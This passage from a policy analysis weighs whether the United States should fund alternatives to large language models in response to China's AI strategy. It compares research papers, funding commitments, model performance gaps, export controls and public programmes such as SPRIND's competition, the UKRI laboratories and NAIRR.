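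Events since then support only part of their argument. China does fund other approaches, and it may gain a lasting advantage in robotics. But its most capable AI systems are LLMs that trail the American ones by some months, and developers have often matched each other's breakthroughs in less than a year.

### From monoculture to defeat

Hannas and colleagues call American AI research a "monoculture". They argue that companies with LLMs to sell have drowned out debate about other routes to AGI and made it harder for universities to pursue them. In their view, China's government plans further ahead and funds several routes at once, so China would already have people working on alternatives if LLMs reached a limit.

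For the United States to lose in this way, LLMs must fall short of AGI, another approach must succeed, China must get there first, and American developers must fail to catch up. If each step had an even chance once the previous ones had happened, the chance of all four would be 1 in 16. A risk of that size could still justify some insurance, because the loss would be large.

The CSET team compares the situation to the solar panel industry, which China decided to lead at the start of the century. China now makes at least 75% of the world's panels. But solar panels already worked by then, and the contest was over who could make them cheaply, whereas nobody yet knows which alternative to LLMs will work, if any. Japan's Fifth Generation project is a closer parallel because it put state money into an unproven kind of AI. China also won in solar partly through economies of scale, so its success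 is an odd argument against scaling.

### What the Chinese scientists think

Zhu Songchun, who directs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, is the most sceptical of the scientists Hannas and colleagues quote. He thinks that adding parameters to existing models cannot produce general AI, because the models lack a cognitive architecture and cannot reason about causes or mathematics. He compares the progress of Chinese LLMs to climbing Mount Everest when the goal is to reach the moon. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences is building a system from spiking neural networks, and believes only AI that mirrors the brain's structure will be truly meaningful and beneficial.

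Tang Jie and Huang Tiejun hold milder views. Tang, a professor at Tsinghua University, says human-level AI must be "embodied in the world", but also that the scaling law "still has a long way to go". Huang, who founded the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, agrees that scaling will keep working. He wants to combine LLMs with brain-inspired systems and with machines that learn by interacting with their surroundings.

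Tang also founded Zhipu, now called Z.ai, one of China's main LLM companies. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026) traces the company's GLM models back to March 2021 and notes that it has worked on such models longer than almost anyone in the industry. Tang can reasonably build LLMs while doubting that they are enough, but those doubts do not show that China is betting on something else.

These opinions also add little independent evidence that LLMs will fall short. Hannas and colleagues acknowledge that Chinese and Western experts raise similar objections because they face the same problems and talk to one another. One critic they quote, former Microsoft executive Shen Xiangyang, endorsed a view he attributed to Gary Marcus.

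### Papers and plans

To check whether China's research matched these statements, the CSET team searched for papers from 2021 onwards that had mainly Chinese authors and mentioned both LLMs and general AI. One search found about 35 papers and a second found 43 more. The lead analyst rejected 15 of the 78 as off topic. A specialist reviewed the remaining 63 and highlighted 24 as examples of work on problems that keep LLMs from becoming general.

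This method can show that such research exists but not how common it is. The team selected papers that address the faults of LLMs, and did not compare their number with the number of Chinese papers that simply try to build better LLMs. A similar search of American papers would also find many critics of LLMs.

Judging by their titles, at least five of the 24 aim to get more out of pretrained models, for example by making them cheaper to adapt, rather than to develop alternatives. Tang wrote one of these with Yang Zhilin, whose LLM company, Moonshot AI, has since taken scaling further than any other developer of open models. In July 2026, it announced Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) describes K3 as by far the largest open-weight model, meaning one whose weights anyone can download.

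The government plans also show that officials want alternatives to LLMs, but as additions to a programme that still centres on them. Beijing's city government issued measures on general AI in May 2023. Four of the five items in the relevant section concern LLMs, and the fifth, on "exploring new paths", covers brain-inspired and embodied AI. In April 2024, Beijing's Haidian district, which has more than 90 developers of large models, issued a three-year plan for embodied AI.

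Chinese officials may also want alternatives to LLMs for political reasons. Hannas and colleagues suggest that LLMs worry the Chinese leadership because nobody can fully inspect them, which makes them hard to censor. Zhu proposes systems that act on built-in values, which could be the state's values. If officials support such work to keep AI under control, their support is weak evidence of which approach they expect to reach AGI first.

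### China's investment in embodied AI

CSET later made a stronger case about one alternative, embodied AI, which acts through a body, such as a robot or a car, or inside a simulated world. *China's Embodied AI* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025) traces its rise in Chinese policy from local plans in 2023 to the premier's annual work report in March 2025. Beijing aims to deploy about 10,000 embodied robots by 2027 and build an industry worth 100 billion yuan ($13.8 billion). Haidian district alone has 297 companies in the field, and eight leading universities plan to offer degrees in it.

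Other researchers agree that China is serious about this. In *Embodied AI*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Zvenyhorodskyi and Singer (2025) conclude that Beijing expects true AI dominance to come from systems that can act on their own in the physical world. Chang, Arcesati and Junusova (2026) examine the same policy in a paper for the Mercator Institute for China Studies (MERICS), also titled *Embodied AI*, but attach less importance to AGI. They list growth and military power among the expected benefits and AGI only as a possible one. They also point to China's shortage of workers and rising wages, which would make a government want robots even if it had no interest in AGI.

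Embodied AI may also depend on LLMs rather than being an alternative to them. In 2023 China's industry ministry advised companies to base the "brain" of humanoid robots on large AI models. Pu Muming, a leading Chinese neuroscientist, thinks an LLM can serve as a robot's brain. If he is right, improvements in LLMs will also improve robots.

The research output is modest so far. The 12 most active Chinese institutions published 199 papers between January 2022 and September 2025, though this total may count joint papers more than once. Hannas and colleagues concede that embodiment will not automatically lead to AGI and that much of the work may only produce better robots.

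### Where Chinese money goes

Budgets would be better evidence of China's priorities than statements and papers. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, listed several large funding commitments in early 2025.

| Commitment | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Bank of China, over five years | $140 billion | The whole AI industry, including chips, data and robots |
| Alibaba, over three years | $52.4 billion | Cloud and AI hardware |
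| Third round of the state chip fund | $47 billion | Making chips in China |
| Alibaba's investment in Moonshot | $1 billion | LLMs |
| Alibaba and Tencent's investment in Zhipu | $341 million | LLMs |
| The state's AI "megaproject" | $300 million | Dozens of small research projects |

The megaproject comes closest to the diversified research that CSET describes, and Alibaba's plan is about 175 times as large. Some of the Bank of China's money will go to robotics, but the bank has not published how much. Beijing's 100 billion yuan is a target for the size of an industry, so it doesn't count as research spending.

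Investors have also favoured LLMs. When Z.ai listed its shares in January 2026, the market valued it at $7 billion. By July it was worth $65 billion, according to CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. That was about 600 times its 2025 revenue of $105 million.

China may still give alternatives a larger share of its research money than the United States does, but the amount matters more than the share. Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026) puts private AI investment in 2025 at $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China. If American investors put 5% of that money into alternatives, they would spend more on them than Chinese investors spent on all AI. These figures leave out Chinese state funding, which could narrow the difference considerably.

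The West is also less concentrated on one approach to AI than it was when CSET described it. The five startups in the earlier funding comparison, all outside China, have raised $3.45 billion for world models, reinforcement learning and neurosymbolic AI, equal to more than a quarter of China's private AI investment in 2025.

### Whether China is pursuing AGI

The rivalry argument assumes that China is trying to reach AGI. ChinaTalk staged a debate on this between a "Believer" and a "Skeptic". The Believer pointed out that the Politburo called for the development of "artificial general intelligence" in 2023 and that the founders of DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu all say they are working towards AGI.

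The Skeptic replied that the Chinese term can also mean "general-purpose AI". A few months after the Politburo meeting, an article in the party newspaper *People's Daily* explained it as AI that can do many tasks. When the industry ministry invited projects on the subject, it asked for data centres with 1,024 graphics chips, while American companies were building clusters of 100,000. The ministry also grouped AGI with the metaverse and humanoid robots.

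ChinaTalk judged that the Skeptic had the stronger case, especially about the government, though it warned that this could change. Some company founders wanted AGI, but officials mostly wanted useful applications. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) has since noted signs in China's latest five-year plan that the government is becoming more interested in AGI.

CSET disputes the contrast between pursuing applications and pursuing AGI. In its view, China does both at once, because machines that work in factories and cities also collect experience that could make them more general. This is plausible, but it makes intentions hard to infer from spending, because a company could buy the same factory robot with or without hoping that it will lead to AGI.

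### Claims about reasoning that events have overtaken

Hannas and colleagues based much of their case on the weaknesses LLMs had in 2024. They wrote that LLMs had no explicit mechanism for reasoning, and that there was no theoretical reason to expect better next-word prediction to produce one. They knew about o1, but thought its improvements did not include a core "reasoning engine". They considered LLMs suitable for work that people can easily judge, such as cover letters and travel itineraries.

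Less than two years later, LLMs had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis and proved that VP ≠ VNP. These results contradict Zhu's claim that LLMs cannot reason mathematically and show that a model can reason well without the separate engine that CSET's team thought necessary. A narrower version of the claim still holds, because developers had to add reinforcement learning to pretraining before models could reason this well.

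Hannas and colleagues could cite that addition as support for their argument, since they describe reinforcement learning as a brain-inspired method that had already produced breakthroughs such as AlphaGo. But American LLM companies made the change themselves, and quickly, so the supposed monoculture did not prevent them from adopting an idea from outside pretraining. DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, in the same month as the CSET report.

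The report's other technical objections have held up better. It claimed that attempts to stop LLMs from making things up had reached dead ends. That claim is now too strong, since one Gemini model guesses on only 4% of the questions it fails to answer correctly, but some of the best models still guess on more than half. Zheng Qinghua, the president of Tongji University, objected that LLMs forget old material when they learn new material, and no developer has yet shown a frontier model that avoids this during everyday use.

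### How far behind Chinese models are

If diversification were giving China an advantage, the performance of Chinese systems might show it. But the usual comparisons cover only LLMs, because China has no other kind of system that competes with LLMs on general tasks.

Epoch AI found that every frontier model between 2023 and the end of 2025 came from the United States. In April 2026, CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated. Stanford's AI Index tracks the gap between US and Chinese models using scores from Arena, a website where people choose the better of two models' answers. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports Bloomberg Intelligence's figure for the gap, and China Daily, a state newspaper, gives a later one in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026).

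| Measure | Date | American lead |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's index of many tests | 2023 to 2025 | 7 months on average (4 to 14) |
| Arena | Early 2026 | 1,503 points to 1,464, or 2.7% |
| CAISI's tests | April 2026 | About 8 months |
| Bloomberg Intelligence | June 2026 | 6% |
| China Daily | October 2026 | About 3% |

The percentages are hard to interpret. Arena scores work like chess ratings, in which only the difference between two scores is meaningful. Adding 1,000 points to every model's score would shrink the 2.7% gap to 1.6% without changing any votes. The 39-point difference means that people would prefer the American model's answer about 56% of the time. Many of their questions are also easy enough for both models to answer well.

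CAISI's tests show how much the gap depends on the task. On a set of science questions, V4 Pro scored 90% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 96%. On one of CAISI's unpublished programming tests, the scores were 44% and 78%. Across all the tests, GPT-5.5 was 460 points ahead on a scale where 400 points multiply the odds of success by ten. If V4 Pro had an even chance of completing a task, GPT-5.5 would have a 93% chance.

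V4 Pro roughly matched American models that were only two months old on the tests DeepSeek chose. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* warns that CAISI, as a US government body, probably has its own political agenda. But CAISI committed to its tests before it saw the results, which makes it harder to select tests to suit a conclusion.

More recent evidence also points both ways. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had, since January, trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. Moonshot reported that Kimi K3 beat Claude Fable 5 on 12 of 35 tests. But in November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the Chinese lag could grow to nine months.

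A fixed lag also matters more when progress speeds up. If time horizons double every seven months, a model seven months behind can handle tasks half as long as the leader's. If they double every 3.6 months, as METR now reports, the same model can handle tasks only about a quarter as long.

### Scarce chips

Since 2022 the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic alone spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers Zhipu and MiniMax combined. Chinese developers have responded to the restrictions by getting more out of each chip. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained R1 with about a tenth of the compute OpenAI used for o1, though the figure for o1 is a guess.

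A shortage of chips may encourage new ideas. A developer with small training runs loses less when a risky method fails, so it can try more of them. DeepSeek, for instance, invented a more efficient form of attention. But nearly all of this work has gone into improving LLMs, and the shortage also makes it harder to test whether a new method works at scale.

Chinese companies can also save compute by training on the outputs of American models. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with Claude. Epoch AI's rough guess is that this reduces the compute needed severalfold, which would narrow a tenfold gap but not close it. American developers could reduce the benefit by keeping their best models private or offering them only to selected customers.

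The export controls may explain some of China's interest in alternatives, since a country with few chips has good reason to look for methods that need fewer. But they cannot explain all of it, because Hannas and colleagues date China's national effort to merge AI with neuroscience to 2016, long before the controls.

Export controls are not the only reason China lacks giant clusters. ChinaTalk's Skeptic cited an estimate that China added more than a million AI chips in 2024, enough in theory for several clusters of 100,000, but their owners had scattered them across small sites and left many idle. Stanford HAI counted 85 public or partly public AI supercomputers in China in 2025 and 41 in North America, yet Chinese companies remain short of compute. Spreading chips this way does not diversify research if each site is too small to test a new approach properly.

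Epoch AI thinks the American lead is unlikely to shrink much in the next two or three years. Tang Jie has suggested it may be growing. After that, the lead will depend on how quickly China learns to make its own advanced chips and how many it can smuggle in or rent abroad.

### Losing customers to cheaper models

American companies could lose business to Chinese rivals even if LLMs remain the best approach. In *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, Gul (2026) contrasts three American frontier developers with dozens of strong Chinese ones. In *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, Lauryn Williams (2026) argues that the American focus on frontier models could be losing ground to a cheaper, open alternative. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), a paper for a US congressional commission, links China's open models to its strength in industry.

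This is a real risk, but diversifying into world models or spiking networks would do little to reduce it. China's advantage comes from having many companies that build the same kind of system and give away the weights. The saving also varies by test. CAISI compared V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, and found that V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven tests, with costs ranging from 53% less to 41% more.

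### What a diversion would cost the leader

Moving resources away from LLMs could also lose the United States the lead it has. Frontier training compute grows about fivefold a year, so a developer that gives up a share s of its compute reaches any given level later by

ln(1/(1 − s))/ln 5 years

| Share of compute moved to other approaches | Delay |
|---|---|
| 5% | 12 days |
| 10% | 24 days |
| 20% | 1.7 months |
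| 50% | 5.2 months |

Moving a tenth of the compute to other approaches would shrink a seven-month lead by about a ninth, and moving half would erase most of it. The risk that diversifying gives ground to rivals is therefore small for a modest shift and serious for a large one, at least if compute is what limits progress.

The delay could be longer if the leading researchers moved along with the chips. It could also grow over time if AI speeds up AI research, because a company whose models are three weeks behind would have weaker help building its next one. Epoch AI considers this effect small so far but expects it to become important within a few years. Anyone who expects this acceleration soon has more reason to worry about losing even a few weeks.

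### How fast a leader could copy a breakthrough

If China found a better approach first, the damage would depend on how long American developers needed to catch up. They would have to learn that the method works, reconstruct it from whatever its inventors published, test it and train a full-size model.

Epoch AI gives two examples of how fast rivals can catch up. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release, even though little information was public. After OpenAI released o1, several other developers produced reasoning models within months, some using several times less compute. Knowing that something is possible saves rivals a great deal of time, because they can concentrate on one method instead of hedging across several.

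In both examples, outsiders were catching up with a leader that had more resources. American companies would be copying from a stronger position. They have more compute for experiments, and Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic pay early-career researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek does. Most Chinese AI researchers who move to American institutions stay there. Chinese developers also publish many of their models' weights, which makes their methods easier to study.

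Suppose that effective compute grows 11-fold a year, as in Fogelson and colleagues' example, and that a Chinese developer is seven months behind an American rival. A discovery that made the Chinese developer's compute go four times as far would bring it level. One that made its compute go 100 times as far would equal 23 months of progress and put the developer 16 months ahead. If the American rival needed seven months to work out the method and three more to train a model, it would regain its old lead in under a year.

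Ten months could still be too long if the discovery let AI improve itself rapidly or had an immediate military use. Copying would also take longer if the Chinese developer kept its method secret, or if few people could understand it because American universities had stopped teaching the subject. This possible shortage of expertise is the most persuasive part of CSET's warning about a monoculture. A few active research groups would do much to prevent it, and would cost far less than matching China's spending.

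Physical equipment is harder to copy than an algorithm. China leads in robots, according to Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (2026), and is setting up centres where robots collect training data. One centre in Shanghai aimed to gather 10 million records by the end of 2025. If general intelligence needs years of experience from millions of machines, an American company could understand the method at once and still lack the robots, the factories to build them and the data. The comparison with solar panels would then fit, because the advantage would lie in manufacturing.

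## Proposals for spreading the investment

Keeping a few research groups active in neglected fields would be cheap insurance against a breakthrough abroad, and several organisations have asked governments to pay for it. Their proposals often combine three policies with very different costs: adding public money for approaches that companies neglect, pushing companies to redirect money from scaling, and helping people use existing AI. The last policy does nothing for rival approaches and may even strengthen LLMs by bringing their developers more customers and revenue.

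Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, and Jack Shanahan, a retired general who ran the Pentagon's AI centre, have argued that the American focus on LLMs distracts companies from practical applications and other approaches to AI. CSET agreed, but warned against abandoning one approach for another and urged the United States to put national resources into several.

### Calls for a portfolio

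Hannas and colleagues want government and institutional support for a range of approaches to general AI. They set no budget, so it is impossible to tell what the plan would cost or displace. They also recommend monitoring Chinese research through open publications, which would be much cheaper and could help American developers copy a discovery faster.

RAND also recommended a portfolio in *Charting Multiple Courses to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), supplementing LLMs with alternatives such as brain-inspired computing and neural networks that have the laws of physics built in. *A World with Smart AI but Not Human-Level AI* (2025), a commentary from the American Enterprise Institute, summarises RAND's reasons for doubting that larger LLMs will be enough. LLMs sound confident when they are wrong, and they recite memorised answers but fail when someone rewords a simple problem. Good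 training text is finite, and the energy is becoming too expensive.

Some of these reasons have held up better than others. Several leading models still guess when they lack the facts, and the supply of text is still limited. But models have also mastered unfamiliar games, which they could not have done by only reciting memorised answers. In RAND's *What to Expect from AI in 2026* (2026), the researcher William Marcellino said in February that LLMs could not "do" mathematics and would always fail as complexity rose. Within nine months they had solved some of the field's most famous problems. A portfolio of approaches is easier to defend as protection against uncertainty than as a response to particular weaknesses, because those weaknesses may disappear before the first grants are spent.

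Jensen, Danks and colleagues (2025), in *Envisioning Possible Futures for AI Research*, rely more on uncertainty. Writing for the Computing Community Consortium, which represents American computing researchers, they point out that each earlier approach to AI also seemed to open a new age until another replaced it. They describe six possible successors:

- neurosymbolic AI
- neuromorphic AI, which runs on hardware that imitates neurons
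- embodied AI
- multi-agent AI, in which specialised systems work together
- human-centred AI, designed from the start to work with people
- quantum AI

They chose directions that were possible but not necessarily likely, so the list doesn't show how much investment each deserves. It is also dated, since LLM developers now run thousands of agents together and the multi-agent approach is hardly neglected. By contrast, Jensen and colleagues call quantum AI "still somewhat speculative" and say that problems with thousands of variables are beyond current quantum machines.

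### Public money for new approaches

Some European governments have gone beyond recommendations. In July, SPRIND (2026), Germany's agency for breakthrough innovation, announced ten finalists for a €125 million competition called Next Frontier AI. Each team gets up to €3 million in the first stage. A jury will then choose up to six teams to receive €8 million each, and up to three of those to receive €15.5 million each in the final stage. A winner could receive up to €26.5 million over two years.

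Teams could enter SPRIND's €125M competition only if their approach promised at least a tenfold improvement in something essential, such as energy use, data efficiency or the ability to keep learning. SPRIND's *The Vision* (2026) excludes incremental improvements to existing designs. The finalists are working on world models for robots, systems that learn from live measurements, and a model trained on the weights of other neural networks, among other ideas. The Next Web's *SPRIND opens applications for €125M competition* explains that European teams would lose on cost and speed if they copied today's leading developers.

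SPRIND takes no shares in the companies it funds. This makes the money more attractive to founders, but if one of the companies becomes worth billions, the public will benefit only indirectly, for example through taxes and jobs.

The United Kingdom is paying universities instead. In June 2026 UKRI, its public research funder, announced up to £60 million for two laboratories. SOFAIR, led by University College London, will look for new designs that run on widely available hardware. BOLD, led by Oxford, will work on new ways of learning, including for robots. The money covers six years, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford to host new UK AI Research Lab* (2026), so each laboratory would get up to about £5 million a year. They also get time on public computers. Almeida (2026), in *UK Commits £40 Million to New AI Lab Targeting Hallucinations*, valued this time at tens of millions of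 pounds when the government planned only one laboratory.

In the United States, the Defense Department's research agency, DARPA, announced a programme on neurosymbolic AI in 2022. But the best-known recent public investment pays for researchers' access to computing, whatever approach they take.

### Public computing for researchers

The National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) gives American academics computing power, data and models that they could not otherwise afford. It began as a pilot in January 2024. The US National Science Foundation runs it with more than 25 private partners, including Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft. Bruch (2026) reports in *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* that NAIRR served about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years.

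In September 2026 NSF began turning the pilot into a permanent service by awarding $35 million over five years for an operations centre. The money pays for management and coordination, not research or new equipment, according to Grantexec's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*. So how much computing academics get will still depend on what agencies and companies contribute. NSF has also announced $83 million for shared data systems, one of which will connect to NAIRR, according to CHTC, a computing centre at the University of Wisconsin.

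Public computing lets academics test ideas that companies ignore, but does not steer them towards such ideas. A team can use its time on NAIRR to adapt an LLM or apply one to biology. If NSF wanted the service to broaden AI research, it could reserve part of the computing time for approaches other than LLMs.

The table compares these programmes with three that UKRI lists in its AI strategy.

| Programme | Main purpose | Budget |
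|---|---|---|
| SPRIND's Next Frontier AI | New approaches | €125 million over two years |
| SOFAIR and BOLD laboratories | New approaches | Up to £60 million over six years |
| NAIRR operations centre | Shared computing | $35 million over five years |
| NSF data systems | Shared data | $83 million |
| UK AI Research Resource | Shared computing | Up to £250 million |
| Upgrade of Cambridge's DAWN supercomputer | Shared computing | £36 million |
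| UK AI for Science | Use of AI in research | Up to £137 million |

On these figures, the United Kingdom is committing nearly five times as much to shared computing as to its two laboratories for new approaches, and more than twice as much to using AI in science.

### Using existing AI, and using less of it

The case for spreading the use of AI holds whether or not scaling stalls. Mazarr and Agachi (2025), in *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era*, expect that applying AI to thousands of tasks in business, government and education could greatly increase productivity and national power. AEI quotes Ethan Mollick's view from April 2025 that even if AI stopped improving then, working out how to use it would bring a decade of major changes. A government that spends on training and reorganisation can therefore expect some return even if scaling stalls, but this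 spending does not protect it against a rival that develops a new approach to AI.

Proposals for "frugal" AI also mostly belong to this policy. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (Ravindran, Venkataraghavan and colleagues, 2026) proposes that public bodies first define the task, then ask whether it needs AI, and only then choose the smallest model that is good enough. It also proposes a cap on total resource use, because cheaper AI can lead people to use much more of it. If each answer took a tenth of the energy but people asked for 20 times as many, total energy use would double.

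Other researchers want smaller datasets. Wilson, Millard and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Preaching and Start Practising Data Frugality for Responsible Development of AI*, cite results in which removing 25–30% of the images from ImageNet's standard training set did not make the trained model less accurate. They estimate, as a lower bound, that researchers trained about 46,000 models on the full set between 2017 and 2025, using 5.46 gigawatt-hours of electricity. A one-gigawatt data centre at full power uses that much in about five and a half hours. Smaller datasets would help academics with tight budgets, but savings of this kind hardly affect the energy use of the AI build-out.

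### Redirecting money from scaling

Public programmes are tiny compared with company budgets. One per cent of the 2025 capital investment of Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta would be about $4.1 billion, nearly 30 times the funding for SPRIND's competition. Redirecting a small share of company spending could therefore do far more than the public programmes. By the formula used earlier, a frontier developer that moved 1% of its compute to other approaches would be delayed by only about two days.

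Governments have few direct ways to make companies invest in other approaches. They could offer tax relief for this research or make it a condition of public contracts, but companies would have an incentive to relabel work they were already doing. Wilson and colleagues mention a 2025 proposal to make frontier developers release small, open models distilled from their large ones. That would help outsiders study LLMs, but it wouldn't fund any alternative to them.

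### Whether officials can choose well

Critics of such programmes can cite Japan's Fifth Generation project as a case of officials backing a losing technology. Jensen and colleagues reply that American agencies, under a deliberate policy of funding several approaches, supported neural networks for decades without foreseeing their success. On this view, officials need not know which approach will win, as long as they support enough of them.

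Competitions with several stages weaken that defence, because a jury eventually has to choose. Suppose each of SPRIND's ten approaches has an independent 5% chance of working. The chance that at least one works is 40%, but if the jury picked its three winners at random, the chance that at least one of those worked would be 14%. The public gets most of the benefit of starting with ten teams only if the early stages produce evidence that helps the jury choose.

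Politics is another risk, because an approach that needs ten years of steady support could do badly under a funder whose priorities change with each election. Government Executive's *The National Science Foundation is building out the government’s AI research infrastructure* (2026) reports that NSF began terminating grants en masse in April 2025, after the Department of Government Efficiency judged them too focused on diversity. Some of the cancelled grants were for deepfake detection and other AI research.

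### Ideas that need large trials

Small grants may not be enough to test methods that show their advantage only at scale. A training run like Grok 4's, at about 340 MW for 72 days, would cost nearly $700 million if compute were priced at the example data centre's break-even rate. A SPRIND winner can receive at most about a twentieth of that, although SPRIND also provides computing infrastructure.

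A small grant can still show whether a larger one is worthwhile. The transformer's growing advantage over the LSTM, for example, was already visible in tiny networks. A funder could therefore require teams to test their method at several sizes and report whether its advantage grows with size. The full-scale version would then need funding. SPRIND plans to help each of its three winners raise €1 billion from public and private investors, eight times the budget of the whole competition.

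### What private investors leave out

Private investors already support several alternatives, and a single funding round for AMI Labs was about seven times the size of SPRIND's competition. Public money for the same kind of company may add little. Some of SPRIND's finalists, for example, work on world models, which investors fund on a much larger scale.

The British programme tries to avoid this overlap. *EPSRC Fundamental AI Research Lab call*, published by the Cambridge data science centre C2D3, explains that the call targeted areas too early or too risky for commercial laboratories to pursue. Public funders can also pay for things that investors rarely fund, such as doctoral students. UKRI has set aside £2 million in each laboratory to support at least ten.

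### Faster progress and safety

Supporting more routes to AGI could also mean reaching it sooner. If two independent approaches each had a 10% chance of succeeding in a given year, the chance of at least one succeeding would be 19%. Reaching AGI sooner is an advantage only if people are ready to control it. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue that the United States should prioritize avoiding disaster on the way to AGI. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) models the race between countries and suggests that shared risks such as misuse and misalignment could give rivals a reason to cooperate.

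Efficient approaches could also weaken export controls, which work only while powerful AI needs large numbers of advanced chips. BOLD aims to build systems that do not need vast centralised computing. If it succeeds, more people will be able to use powerful AI, including people who want to misuse it. Funders that already review projects between stages could make safety tests a condition of the next payment.

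### When to change the split

SPRIND is one of the few funders to set a numerical entry requirement, but a fixed tenfold advantage may not last. If LLM developers keep improving training efficiency threefold a year, they will match a tenfold saving in compute in about 25 months, roughly when the competition ends. An advantage that grows with scale would be a better reason to increase funding.

The other thresholds in this table are judgements based on figures given earlier.

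| Measurement | Latest figure | Value that would justify a change | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling time of METR's time horizons | 3.6 months | More than 7 months for a year, with compute still growing fivefold | More for other approaches |
| A new method's saving in compute over LLMs | Differs by method | Tenfold, and growing across three model sizes | Much larger grants for that method |
| Private money for an approach | $2.3 billion for world models at three start-ups | More than ten times the public money | Public money to a more neglected approach |
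| Organisations crediting AI with 5% or more of profit | About 6% | Still below 10% in 2028 | More for training and use |

The condition about compute in the first row excludes slowdowns caused by a chip shortage, since a shortage would also hold back world models.

Funders could also track how much models gain from synthetic text. Price, Alkire and Ahmadi (2025), in *Algorithmic Advancement in Artificial Intelligence*, expect small systems to dominate if developers can generate more data but cannot find algorithms that learn much from it. In Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, doubling the training text cuts the loss due to limited data by about 18%. If doubling the text with synthetic data cut that loss by less than 9%, funders would have good reason to move money towards methods that need less data.
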